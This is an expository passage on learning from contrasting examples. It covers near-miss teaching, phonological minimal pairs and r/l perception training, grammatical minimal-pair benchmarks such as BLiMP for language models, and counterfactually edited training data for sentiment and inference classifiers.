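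When asked, most participants said they had wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues suggest that, without realising it, they may also have allowed for a learner who may not know which feature the teacher has in mind. A toothbrush and a building, for example, differ in colour, material, use and much else.

The researchers turned this idea into a model. Each object has a graspability score between 0 and 1, with the true cutoff at ½, and random scores on several irrelevant features. The learner considers one feature at a time and picks at random a cutoff that fits the examples so far. Suppose the teacher shows a graspable object with score a and a non-graspable one with score b. On graspability, every cutoff between b and a still fits. On each irrelevant feature, every cutoff between the two objects' scores fits as well. If c is the total length of these irrelevant intervals,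 the learner's expected error on a new object is

[(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)].

The error is smallest when b = 1 − a and a = (1 − c + √(c² + 2c)) / 2. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the best a is ½, at the boundary. Two random scores are a third apart on average, so nine irrelevant features give a typical c of 3, and the best a is then about 0.94. A wrong cutoff for graspability still sorts many objects correctly, whereas a cutoff for colour is no better than chance. The teacher therefore does best to choose examples that are consistent with many graspability rules.

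The formula gives these error rates after two examples:

| Pair shown | No irrelevant features | Nine irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects at the boundary | 0% | 50% |
| The two most extreme objects | 25% | 44% |

With nine irrelevant features, the extreme pair is only slightly better. Most of the progress comes from later examples, because each one makes it less likely that an irrelevant feature still separates all the graspable objects from all the others. As the examples rule out these features, the best choices move towards the boundary. With nine irrelevant features and examples shown in pairs, the model's recommended graspable objects have scores of roughly 0.94, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61, which resembles the sequence participants used when they started from the extremes.

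The formula also explains why these results don't count against near misses. The two objects in its boundary pair are close in graspability but differ at random in every other way. If the teacher could use two suitcases that were identical except for weight, one just light enough to lift and one just too heavy, c would be 0 and the boundary pair would again be best. The participants couldn't make such a pair because their photographs showed unrelated everyday objects.

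Khan and colleagues planned to test their explanation with objects that have no irrelevant features, where the model predicts people will start at the boundary. Without such a test, their results could be explained just as well by a simpler idea, that people like to begin with clear cases. The study also can't show which order teaches better, since the robot learned nothing. The researchers do cite an experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to distinguish English r and l better when training began with exaggerated sounds.

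### Variation theory and a labelling tool

Variation theory, proposed by the education researcher Ference Marton, combines the two kinds of comparison. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this theory, learners need to see a defining feature change while the rest stays the same, and separately to see superficial features change. Rotating a triangle is a label-preserving edit, and a student who sees triangles at various angles can learn that orientation doesn't matter. The student also needs a near miss, such as a square of the same size and colour, to learn that the number of sides does matter.

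Gebreegziabher and colleagues used the theory to build Mocha, a tool that helps a person teach a program to label text. As the person labels sentences, the program looks for word patterns that fit each label. One pattern might be that restaurant reviews containing "delicious" or "good" are about the product. A language model, GPT-4o, then rewrites a sentence so that it still fits the pattern but seems to need a different label. "Breakfast was delicious" could become a sentence in which breakfast is "good but overpriced", which is about price. The person accepts or corrects the new label, and the program revises its patterns. The tool thus generates near misses for the program's current rules, whereas Winston relied on the teacher to supply them.

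Eighteen people tried the tool, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. Nine labelled Yelp reviews as being about price, service, environment or products, and nine labelled passages from tales by emotion. Each person worked for 25 minutes under each of three conditions, in varying order:

| Rewritten sentences | Average number of items labelled |
|---|---|
| Made without variation theory | 70.8 |
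| Made with variation theory | 69.7 |
| Made with variation theory, with unchanged words in grey and changed words in black | 84.6 |

If participants spent the whole session labelling, they took about 18 seconds per item with the highlighting and 21 or 22 without it. The first rewritten sentence took them about the same time in every condition, but they finished a batch significantly faster with the highlighting than in either other condition (p < 0.0001 for both). Variation theory alone made no significant difference to speed. As in the museum, people seem to benefit from a small difference only if they can find it easily. Participants also felt that they learned more about the data with the highlighting, though the researchers didn't test whether they had. Ratings of mental effort and ease of use didn't differ significantly.

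A drawback of highlighting is that it directs attention away from everything that stays the same. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite work by Estes and Hasson on differences where a feature of one item has no counterpart in the other. For example, a car's engine and a plane's engine differ in size, but the plane's wings, which the car lacks, are more informative about what a plane is.

The programs also did better with the rewritten sentences. Their average F1 score across the 18 participants rose from 0.52 to 0.72. F1 combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are correct), which rose from 0.63 to 0.87, and recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds), which rose from 0.47 to 0.64. F1 rose for 16 programs and fell for two, including the one that had scored highest before, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.78.

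It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from contrast. The programs trained with rewritten sentences had more labelled data than the others, and the researchers didn't test programs given the same number of extra ordinary sentences instead. They also didn't report separate scores for sentences made with and without variation theory.

One participant's session does show how the contrast could help. The program had learned to label passages as fearful if they contained the word "sister" or a synonym. After the participant labelled rewritten passages that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, the program dropped the rule. Its new patterns included words like "frighten", but also "stand" and "small". The researchers considered these more appropriate, but passages containing "stand" or "small" need not express fear, so the rewritten passages had removed one spurious feature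 while leaving room for others.

Participants often disagreed about the labels. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.67 for the reviews and 0.41 for the emotions. Agreement was higher between each program and the person who had taught it, averaging 0.76 and 0.87 on a similar measure for pairs. The programs were learning individual people's boundaries, which differed considerably for emotions.

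The pairs also changed some participants' minds about the right label. One went back to a review labelled "service" and added "product", reasoning that for a business like a doctor's office, the service is the product. Another labelled a rewritten passage both sad and fearful because she still had the original story in mind, and said she would probably have called it only sad on its own. The teacher's label for one passage therefore depended on the other passage she had just read, although a matched pair is meant to show the learner where the boundary lies.

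## Minimal pairs in linguistics

Linguists studying an unfamiliar language use minimal pairs to find out where a boundary lies, and the language's speakers supply the labels. This differs from teaching with near misses, where the teacher already has a view of the boundary when picking the example.

### Swapping one sound

A linguist replaces one sound in a word, keeps the rest the same, and asks a speaker whether it is still the same word. Changing the s in "sip" to z gives "zip". The vocal cords vibrate during z but not during s. English speakers hear two words with different meanings, so s and z are separate phonemes of English, meaning that the difference between them can distinguish words.

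Swapping one sound for another often leaves the word unchanged. An English speaker can end "stop" with a small puff of air or with the lips still closed, and it is the same word either way, so for English speakers this swap is a label-preserving edit.

A difference that marks a boundary in one language can be irrelevant in another. In Thai, p with a puff of air and p without one are separate phonemes. English has both sounds, in "pin" and "spin", but no two English words differ only in the puff. Italian "pala" (shovel) and "palla" (ball) differ in the length of the l. In Kono, a language of Sierra Leone, the same sounds mean "to mature" with a high tone and "rice" with a low one. Some American speakers pronounce "bag" and "beg" alike, so the two words are a minimal pair for some English speakers but not for others. Sign languages have minimal pairs too. In German Sign Language, "shoes" and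 "socks" differ only in the shape of the hands, which is evidence that signs consist of smaller parts.

One minimal pair is enough to show that a sound difference can distinguish words, but not that it does so in every position. Russian distinguishes s from z, yet "bes" (demon) and "bez" (without) sound identical when said alone. A pair also doesn't locate the boundary exactly, because a clear s and a clear z don't show how speakers would classify a sound halfway between them.

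A missing minimal pair proves much less. The language may lack the word that would complete the pair, or the two sounds may never occur in the same position. In English, h comes only at the start of a syllable and the ng of "sing" only at the end, so no frame fits both. The p of "pin" and the p of "spin" never share a frame either. Linguists treat the two kinds of p as one phoneme because they sound alike, and h and ng as two because they don't, a distinction the substitution test alone can't make.

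### Training Japanese listeners to hear r and l

Japanese has no contrast between r and l, so "right" and "light" can sound like the same word to a Japanese speaker. *Embodied Speech*, a review of research on how people process and learn speech sounds, describes a theory that this happens because listeners hear a foreign sound as the native sound it most resembles. According to the theory, they find such a sound harder to learn than one unlike any in their own language.

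Teachers have used minimal pairs against this sort of problem since the 1940s. In a typical drill, the teacher reads out either "He slipped on the floor" or "He slept on the floor", and the students say which they heard. Such drills suit an experiment because the correct answer is always clear, though critics have called them artificial.

*High or low?* (Giannakopoulou, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment from 1984, in which Strange and Dittmann trained Japanese listeners with computer-made sounds that ran in small steps from "rock" to "lock". The listeners improved on these sounds and on a similar series from "rake" to "lake", but not on natural recordings of other word pairs.

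Logan, Lively and Pisoni had more success in 1991. They used recordings of several speakers saying 67 pairs of real words, with r and l in various positions. Over 15 sessions, Japanese listeners heard one word at a time, chose between the two written words in its pair and learned immediately whether they were right. The listeners improved, and the improvement carried over to new words from a speaker they had never heard.

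Lively, Logan and Pisoni (1993), in *Training Japanese listeners to identify English /r/ and /l/. II*, tested whether the number of speakers mattered. In their first experiment, listeners again trained with several speakers. Their accuracy rose by a moderate but statistically significant amount, they answered faster, and they could apply what they had learned to new words from an unfamiliar speaker. A second group, trained with only one speaker, improved during training but couldn't transfer the improvement to a new voice. Lively and colleagues concluded that listeners form categories tied to the voices and positions they have heard, and that variety makes those categories robust.

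Both groups had contrasting pairs, so on this evidence the contrast was not enough. However, besides the number of speakers, the two experiments also differed in their listeners, and r and l occurred in three kinds of position in the first and five in the second. The result for one speaker could also reflect that speaker's voice. Bradlow (1995) describes a follow-up with five groups, each trained with a different single speaker. Three groups did not improve significantly between the tests before and after training and did poorly with new recordings, but the other two improved significantly. Training with a single speaker can therefore be enough, at least for improvement on the test, depending on the speaker.

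In *Training Japanese listeners to identify English /r/ and /l/. III*, Lively, Pisoni and colleagues (1994) repeated the training with people who spoke only Japanese. The trainees improved over three weeks and kept much of the benefit for months. Although they had trained with several speakers, their accuracy on new words still depended on who was speaking.

Later comparisons have made the advantage of training with several speakers less certain. Brekelmans and colleagues (2022), in *Does high variability training improve the learning of non-native phoneme contrasts*, repeated the original comparison with 166 people and found only ambiguous evidence of the advantage. FORRT's *Training Japanese listeners to identify English /r/ and /l/*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed, because listeners learned in both conditions and did equally well during training.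 There may still be a benefit, but a large one should have been easy to see with so many more participants than a typical training study has.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the vowels of "bean" and "bin", which Greek speakers find hard to tell apart. They randomly assigned 52 eight-year-olds and 41 adults to ten sessions of a word-learning game with either one speaker or four. Both age groups improved more during training with one speaker. On a later test of picking the odd one out of three words, children trained with one speaker also improved more, even on words outside the training. But this result is weak because the groups of children happened to differ before training. Adults trained with four speakers had a slight and inconsistent advantage on the test.

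The researchers also cite two studies of tone in which training with several speakers helped only people who were already good at hearing pitch, while the others learned better from a single speaker. If the same is true of r and l, the average result of an experiment would depend on who took part. Training with many speakers is still one of the most common methods for teaching foreign speech sounds, according to *Embodied Speech*.

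### What the contrast supplies and what variety supplies

Hearing "right" and "light" teaches a listener that a difference in the first sound changes the word. If the same person always speaks, the listener can't tell whether that difference depends on the person's voice. A second speaker lets the listener find out, so training with several speakers provides both comparisons that variation theory recommends, between different words in the same voice and between the same word in different voices.

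The best support for this division of labour comes from infants. At 14 months, children who can hear the difference between b and p still struggle to learn two new words that differ only in those sounds. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe experiments with the made-up words "buk" and "puk" in which infants learned which word went with which object if they heard several speakers, but not if they heard only one. Variation in the irrelevant features helped them, rather than the wider range of b's and p's that several speakers produce. The experimenters tested this by varying the main cue that separates b from p, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. Infants who heard one speaker with varied delays failed again, while those who heard many speakers with the delay held constant succeeded.

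One proposed mechanism is that the infant associates every constant feature of the sound with the object. If one woman says both words, the infant associates her voice with both objects, which makes the words seem more alike. If many speakers say the words, the infant doesn't associate any single voice with either object, and the difference between b and p stands out.

Adding more speakers can't help when every speaker produces a second difference between the words in a pair. "Bean" and "bin" differ in one phoneme, but the vowel of "bean" differs in quality and is usually longer too. Native speakers rely mostly on quality, while learners from many language backgrounds rely heavily on length. These learners can score well in a drill and still mishear "bean" when someone says it quickly. In an earlier study of Greek learners, researchers edited some recordings to give both vowels the same length,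 so that learners could not use length to tell them apart. Spelling can also give the answer away, since English often writes the longer vowel with two letters.

### From pairs of words to pairs of sentences

Grammarians also use minimal pairs, usually a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it very slightly. *The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs* (BLiMP; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses such pairs to test language models, programs that estimate how probable each next word is in a text. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 areas of grammar.

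Linguists wrote a template for each set that fixes the order of the phrases. A program then filled the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, which the researchers had annotated with grammatical and semantic features so that, for instance, a verb would get a suitable object. The two sentences in each pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry or in word order. Where possible, the researchers made the same violation in more than one way. For "Rachelle had bought that chair", one set changes the noun to give "that chairs", and another changes "that" to give "those chair". A model that merely favours singular nouns would do well on the first set, but this preference would not help it on the second, where both sentences have the same noun.

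The researchers multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word in a sentence, then compare the products for the two sentences. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher product, so guessing would score 50%. It needs no extra training and doesn't have to understand a question about grammar. The comparison also removes much of the effect of factors other than grammar. Length and rare words lower a sentence's probability, but the two sentences in a pair are nearly equal in both. An odd meaning also matters less, because a strange sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" has an equally strange ungrammatical partner.

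Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, 6,700 judgments in all. The majority agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers dropped two other sets because the majority agreed with too few of their labels.

The table gives examples and scores for three areas of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tested four models, and GPT-2 did best. The simplest model used counts of sequences of up to five words.

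| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentence | Word counts | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 areas | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

The word-count model does surprisingly well on "broke" and "broken", because a sequence like "broken the" is rare in ordinary text. So passing such a pair is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. The reflexive pronouns in the first row are more informative, because word counts don't help there.

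*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues have an answer on plausibility, because implausibility affects both sentences in a pair equally, but their answer on variety is weaker. A thousand sentences from one template test many words in only one construction, and a model might handle the same rule less well in sentences that people write.

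Researchers who built similar tests for other languages could not simply translate BLiMP. English marks number on the verb, as in "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cat annoys Tim", but Mandarin verbs have no such endings. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes CLiMP, a Chinese version with 16,000 pairs, which covers nine areas of grammar instead of BLiMP's twelve for this reason. It also describes DistilLingEval, a German set with 82,711 items covering eight areas. Two newer Chinese sets, ZhoBLiMP and SLING, have 35,400 and 39,976 pairs.

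In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 again, alongside Llama-3-70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They report that the models got about 80% of English pairs right. This figure covers several collections of pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-2's earlier 81.5%. Both models are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. Scoring a model on this test requires access to its probabilities, which companies don't always provide for their newest products.

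### Does a higher probability mean better grammar?

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although nobody would expect to hear it. The same words in reverse are just as unexpected but ungrammatical. If improbable sentences can be grammatical, a test based on probability seems to measure the wrong thing. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that language models don't distinguish likelihood from grammaticality. Evelina Leivada and colleagues add that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it with another. They argue that if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some cutoff and ungrammatical ones below it.

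Some critics prefer to ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues reply that this tests more than grammar, because a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn sentence structure just as well and still be unable to answer.

They defend minimal pairs with a simple theory of where sentences come from. Someone has a message m to express, and either follows the rules of the language (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then a sum over all messages and both values of g:

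P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The theory assumes that each message m has exactly one grammatical sentence. Suppose that speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and that K different errors are possible. If P(m) is the probability of the message, the grammatical sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and a sentence with one particular error has a probability of about ε × (1 − ε) / K × P(m). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε. With ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, whether the message is about shopping or about sleeping ideas.

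The cancellation works only if both sentences express the same message. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model could reasonably give it the higher probability.

A one-word difference doesn't guarantee a shared message either. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues, who use these sentences as an illustration, count both pairs as minimal, but by their own reasoning only "The moon emerge" and "The moon emerges" share a message. A test builder has to work out which correct sentence a reader would take the faulty one for.

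The theory also explains why no cutoff should exist. A grammatical sentence with a rare message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. Sentence length alone would also rule out a cutoff. The probabilities of all possible sentences can't add up to more than 1, so only a finite number of sentences can exceed any given value. Grammar allows infinitely many sentences, so nearly all of them must be less probable than "The moon emerge".

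Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. When a grammatical sentence had a high probability, its ungrammatical partner tended to have one too, as expected if a sentence's probability depends partly on its message. This correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart. The researchers also used ratings from people who had judged each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Pairs with a larger gap in ratings tended to have a larger gap in probability. In English, this correlation also weakened as the meanings diverged, but a much smaller Chinese set of 213 pairs showed no clear pattern.

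They then pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairs, and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical. They used raw probability and four adjusted scores, some of which corrected for length or for how common the words were. The best AUC was 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.75 can be compared with the 80% for matched pairs. The two figures come from slightly different collections, but the gap suggests that matching the sentences helps only modestly once a score allows for length.

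Poor separation doesn't settle the dispute, because it would occur if models knew grammar and messages varied, but also if models knew no grammar. The agreement with human ratings is better evidence, since those people saw no pairs and still ranked the sentences in a similar way. But it doesn't answer Leivada's objection, because passing all 67,000 pairs in BLiMP only shows that a model can put two sentences in the right order, while a person can look at one sentence and say that it isn't English.

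## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten to flip the label

In BLiMP, a language model gets both sentences of a pair, but a classifier has to label each text on its own. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues used contrasting texts as training data. They trained classifiers on film reviews and sentence pairs, along with counterfactual versions that crowd workers had edited to flip the label, so that a word like "horror", which was more common in negative reviews, would stop predicting the label.

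### What the editors did

The researchers drew 2,500 reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), half positive and half negative, after leaving out the longest fifth. Two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rewrote each review under the rules for counterfactual edits, which required the text to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and change no more than necessary.

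One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 stars out of 10. Another changed a sentence calling the world of Atlantis fantastic to say it "is supposed to be fantastic". The second edit leaves a word of praise in a negative review, so a classifier that relies only on such words will mislabel it.

Over four weeks, the researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They dropped 60 reviews for which they had approved neither version, and randomly chose one approved version of each of the others. This left 2,440 originals with one edit each: 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

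Two editors rarely made the same changes. Of all the word positions that either editor changed, both changed only about a quarter on average. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. There are many ways to reverse the verdict of a long review, so an edit shows only one set of changes that is enough to do it. Other words may matter just as much.

For natural language inference (NLI), the researchers took 2,500 pairs from SNLI, a corpus based on photo captions. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", a contradiction. Other workers rewrote only the premise. One premise described a woman cutting something with scissors, which entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed the premise so that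 she is reading about scissors. The dataset labels the new pair a contradiction, although she could be using a tool while she reads.

Each original pair needed four edits because workers rewrote each of its two sentences once for each of the two other labels. After other workers had checked the labels, the researchers discarded about 9% of the data and kept 6,664 rewritten pairs for training. They paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check. Revising a film review took five minutes in their pilot, so the pay for revisions was about $7.80 an hour. The whole project cost $10,778.14, and 518 people wrote edits used in the final data.

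### Results on film reviews

The researchers trained several classifiers. One was a small recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. Another was BERT, a larger model that Google had already trained on a lot of general text. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each labelled correctly.

| Training reviews | Recurrent network, original tests | Recurrent network, rewritten tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, rewritten tests |
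|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.7 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 rewritten | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

(The paper gives the 81.7% in its text, but 81.5% in its own results table.)

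The network trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones. Doubling the number of originals raised its score by only four points, whereas adding the same number of rewritten reviews raised it by 36. The network trained only on rewritten reviews did poorly on the originals. One possible explanation is that words like "horror" go with negative reviews in the originals, so when editors keep the word and reverse the verdict, it goes with positive ones. Either set alone teaches a classifier a shortcut, and the two shortcuts cancel only when it trains on both.

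A linear classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. One trained on only the original reviews treated "romantic", "will" and "my" as signs of a positive review and "horror", "jesus" and "script" as signs of a negative one. After training on both the original and rewritten reviews, the classifier gave these words little weight.

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained classifiers on what was left. The remaining text fits either label, so it shouldn't help a classifier tell them apart. Three of the simpler classifiers still labelled between 57.8% and 60.2% of ordinary test reviews correctly, presumably by using clues such as genre. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy had also fallen much less than the recurrent network's on the rewritten tests, and the researchers suggest that its earlier training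 on varied text had protected it.

The scores on rewritten reviews probably overstate what the classifiers learned about sentiment. The same pool of workers rewrote the training and test reviews in the same batch, under the same instructions. When the researchers trained BERT to tell original reviews from rewritten ones, it was right 77.3% of the time, so the workers' edits had a recognisable style. Workers who made a review positive most often added words like "great", "best" and "amazing". A classifier trained on hundreds of such edits can learn how these workers signal a reversal, in addition to what makes a review positive. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which compares human edits with machine-written ones, offers a similar explanation for why training on human edits gave the best scores on human-edited tests.

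Testing on text from other sources avoids this problem. Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews to compare classifiers trained on 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten film reviews with classifiers trained on 3,400 originals. Including the rewritten reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Nearly every other classifier improved too, some by much more.

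Some of these gains shrank in a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), which rebalanced the outside tests so that half the texts were positive. A simple classifier based on word counts had gained 15.7 points on Amazon and 12.1 on Yelp in the first study, but it gained 4.3 and 4.0 on the balanced tests. Much of its earlier advantage may therefore have come from the mix of labels in the original tests. On the balanced tests, BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Yelp and 10.2 on Twitter.

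### Results on sentence pairs

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues compared a combined set of about 8,300 pairs, a fifth of them original and the rest rewritten, with 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and with the full set of 500,000. BERT's accuracy was as follows.

| Training pairs | Original tests | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original and rewritten | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
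| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the combined set, rather than the same number of ordinary pairs, lowered scores by 4.3 points on the original tests. It raised them by 20 points on rewritten premises but only 3.5 on rewritten hypotheses. The loss on the original tests may have occurred because five versions of 1,670 caption pairs cover fewer scenes than 8,300 separate pairs. Training on the full corpus of 500,000 ordinary pairs gave better results than the combined set on rewritten hypotheses and far better results on the original tests, but scored about ten points lower on rewritten premises.

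The large gain on rewritten premises comes from how the workers made them. Each hypothesis appears with different premises and different labels, so a classifier that uses only the hypothesis must fail. Such a classifier, trained on the full corpus, still scored its usual 69% on the original pairs but only 15.4% on those with rewritten premises, less than half the accuracy of guessing.

This score is almost exactly what we would expect from the classifier's error rate on the original pairs. When workers rewrite only the premise, the hypothesis stays the same, so the classifier repeats its answer. An answer that was right for the original is wrong for both edits, because both have new labels, while an answer that was wrong for the original is right for one of the two edits. The classifier was wrong on 31% of the originals, so it should get half of that, or 15.5%, of the edited pairs right.

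Rewriting the hypothesis gives weaker protection, because the new sentence can contain the same accidental clues as the old one. The classifier given only hypotheses scored 53.2% on the rewritten ones, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. For example, workers who turned an entailment into a contradiction often added "no", and a classifier can use that word to predict the label without the premise. When trained only on rewritten pairs of both kinds, the same type of classifier did no better than guessing on any of the tests.

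As with the reviews, the training and test edits came from the same project. The 20-point gain therefore shows that the rewritten data made BERT rely less on the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how well BERT would do with sentences that other people wrote for other purposes.

### Why rewriting should help

The follow-up paper explains the gains with a small causal model. Suppose a hidden factor z, such as a film's budget, affects both the strength of a review's praise, p, and its genre words, g. The label y depends only on p. A learner predicts y as the weighted sum w₁p + w₂g.

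If the learner can measure p exactly, the best weight for g is zero, since genre adds nothing once the praise is known. If it measures p with some error, g becomes useful, because g gives information about z and therefore about the part of p that the error hides. Set every link in the model to strength 1 and every source of random variation to variance 1, and let s be the variance of the measurement error. The paper's formulas then reduce to

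w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and w₂ = s / (3 + 2s).

Without error, the weights on praise and genre are 1 and 0. With s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3 they are equal. Kaushik and colleagues argue that although a classifier can read every word of a review, a network trained on a limited number of texts represents their meaning imperfectly, which has the same effect as measurement error.

If an editor writes a second version of every review, reversing the sentiment but keeping the genre words, then genre, like the sand in the gull and pigeon photographs, no longer helps predict the label. The best w₂ is then zero, however large s is.

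The researchers also consider a version in which causation runs the other way, from the reviewer's opinion to the words. The editor then has to write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. Here, a learner trained on the originals gives genre some weight even without measurement error, and the edits again remove that weight.

Both versions assume that the editor changes everything relevant to the label and nothing else. Joshi and He point out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the robust features. Kaushik and colleagues call their own analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text differs from a model with a few neatly separated variables.

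### Scrambling the edited and the unedited words

The causal model implies two testable predictions. Extra error in p should make the learner rely more on genre and perform worse on texts from other sources, where genre and praise may not go together. Extra error in g should make it rely more on praise again.

To add error, the researchers replaced words in the 1,700 original training reviews with random ones and trained classifiers on the altered text. In some runs they replaced words the editors had changed, which stand for p, and in others they replaced words the editors had left alone, which stand for g. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT when trained on reviews with every word of one kind replaced.

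| Words replaced in training | Linear, IMDb | Linear, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| All edited words | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| All unedited words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

Replacing the edited words reduced both classifiers to near guessing on Yelp. Most people would have expected this without a causal model, since the editors had mainly changed words that express an opinion. The linear classifier's results after losing every unedited word are more telling. It got ten points worse on film reviews but slightly better on Yelp, and it also improved on Amazon and Twitter. This treatment destroyed far more text than the other, since most words in a review are unedited.

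BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Its accuracy on Yelp rose to 85.4% when the researchers replaced a tenth of the unedited words, but fell by more than 13 points when they replaced them all. On the rewritten reviews, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 92.8% after the first tenth. It rose about as much when they replaced a tenth of the words that an automatic method had marked as important, so this gain isn't evidence that the human editors had found the right words.

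For NLI, the researchers used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. Scrambling the highlighted words cut BERT's accuracy on one part of MultiNLI, the corpus of more varied English, from 75.6% to 53.3%. Scrambling the unhighlighted words cut it to 70.8%, so the improvement didn't appear here. The difference between the two drops is also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Many of these pairs had more highlighted words than unhighlighted ones, so scrambling the highlighted words did more damage.

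The researchers then tested whether programs could replace the human editors, using four systems from 2017 to 2020 that flip a sentence between positive and negative. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% with the programs' rewrites added to its training data, compared with 80.0% with the same amount of original text and 83.3% with human edits. Human edits also did best on Twitter and Yelp. But these programs were primitive by present standards, and they rewrote each sentence separately, so they couldn't keep a whole review coherent.

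### The same kind of edit as a test

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage in training on edited examples over a similar amount of ordinary data, but it still endorses such edits for testing. Tests of this kind predate the rewritten reviews. In 2011, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

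A program that ignores the last word gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from guessing. Counting only the pairs in which both answers are right distinguishes the program from a guesser, because a guesser would get about a quarter of the pairs right and the program would get none.

Gardner and colleagues, who cite the challenge as a forerunner, applied the same principle to groups of edits. Their consistency score is the share of groups that a model gets entirely right. The table shows their results for all ten datasets. The scores measure different things (some give partial credit for an overlapping answer, for example), so they are comparable only within a row. Even within a row, the consistency score is stricter than the other two.

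| Dataset and task | Original tests | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: what does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
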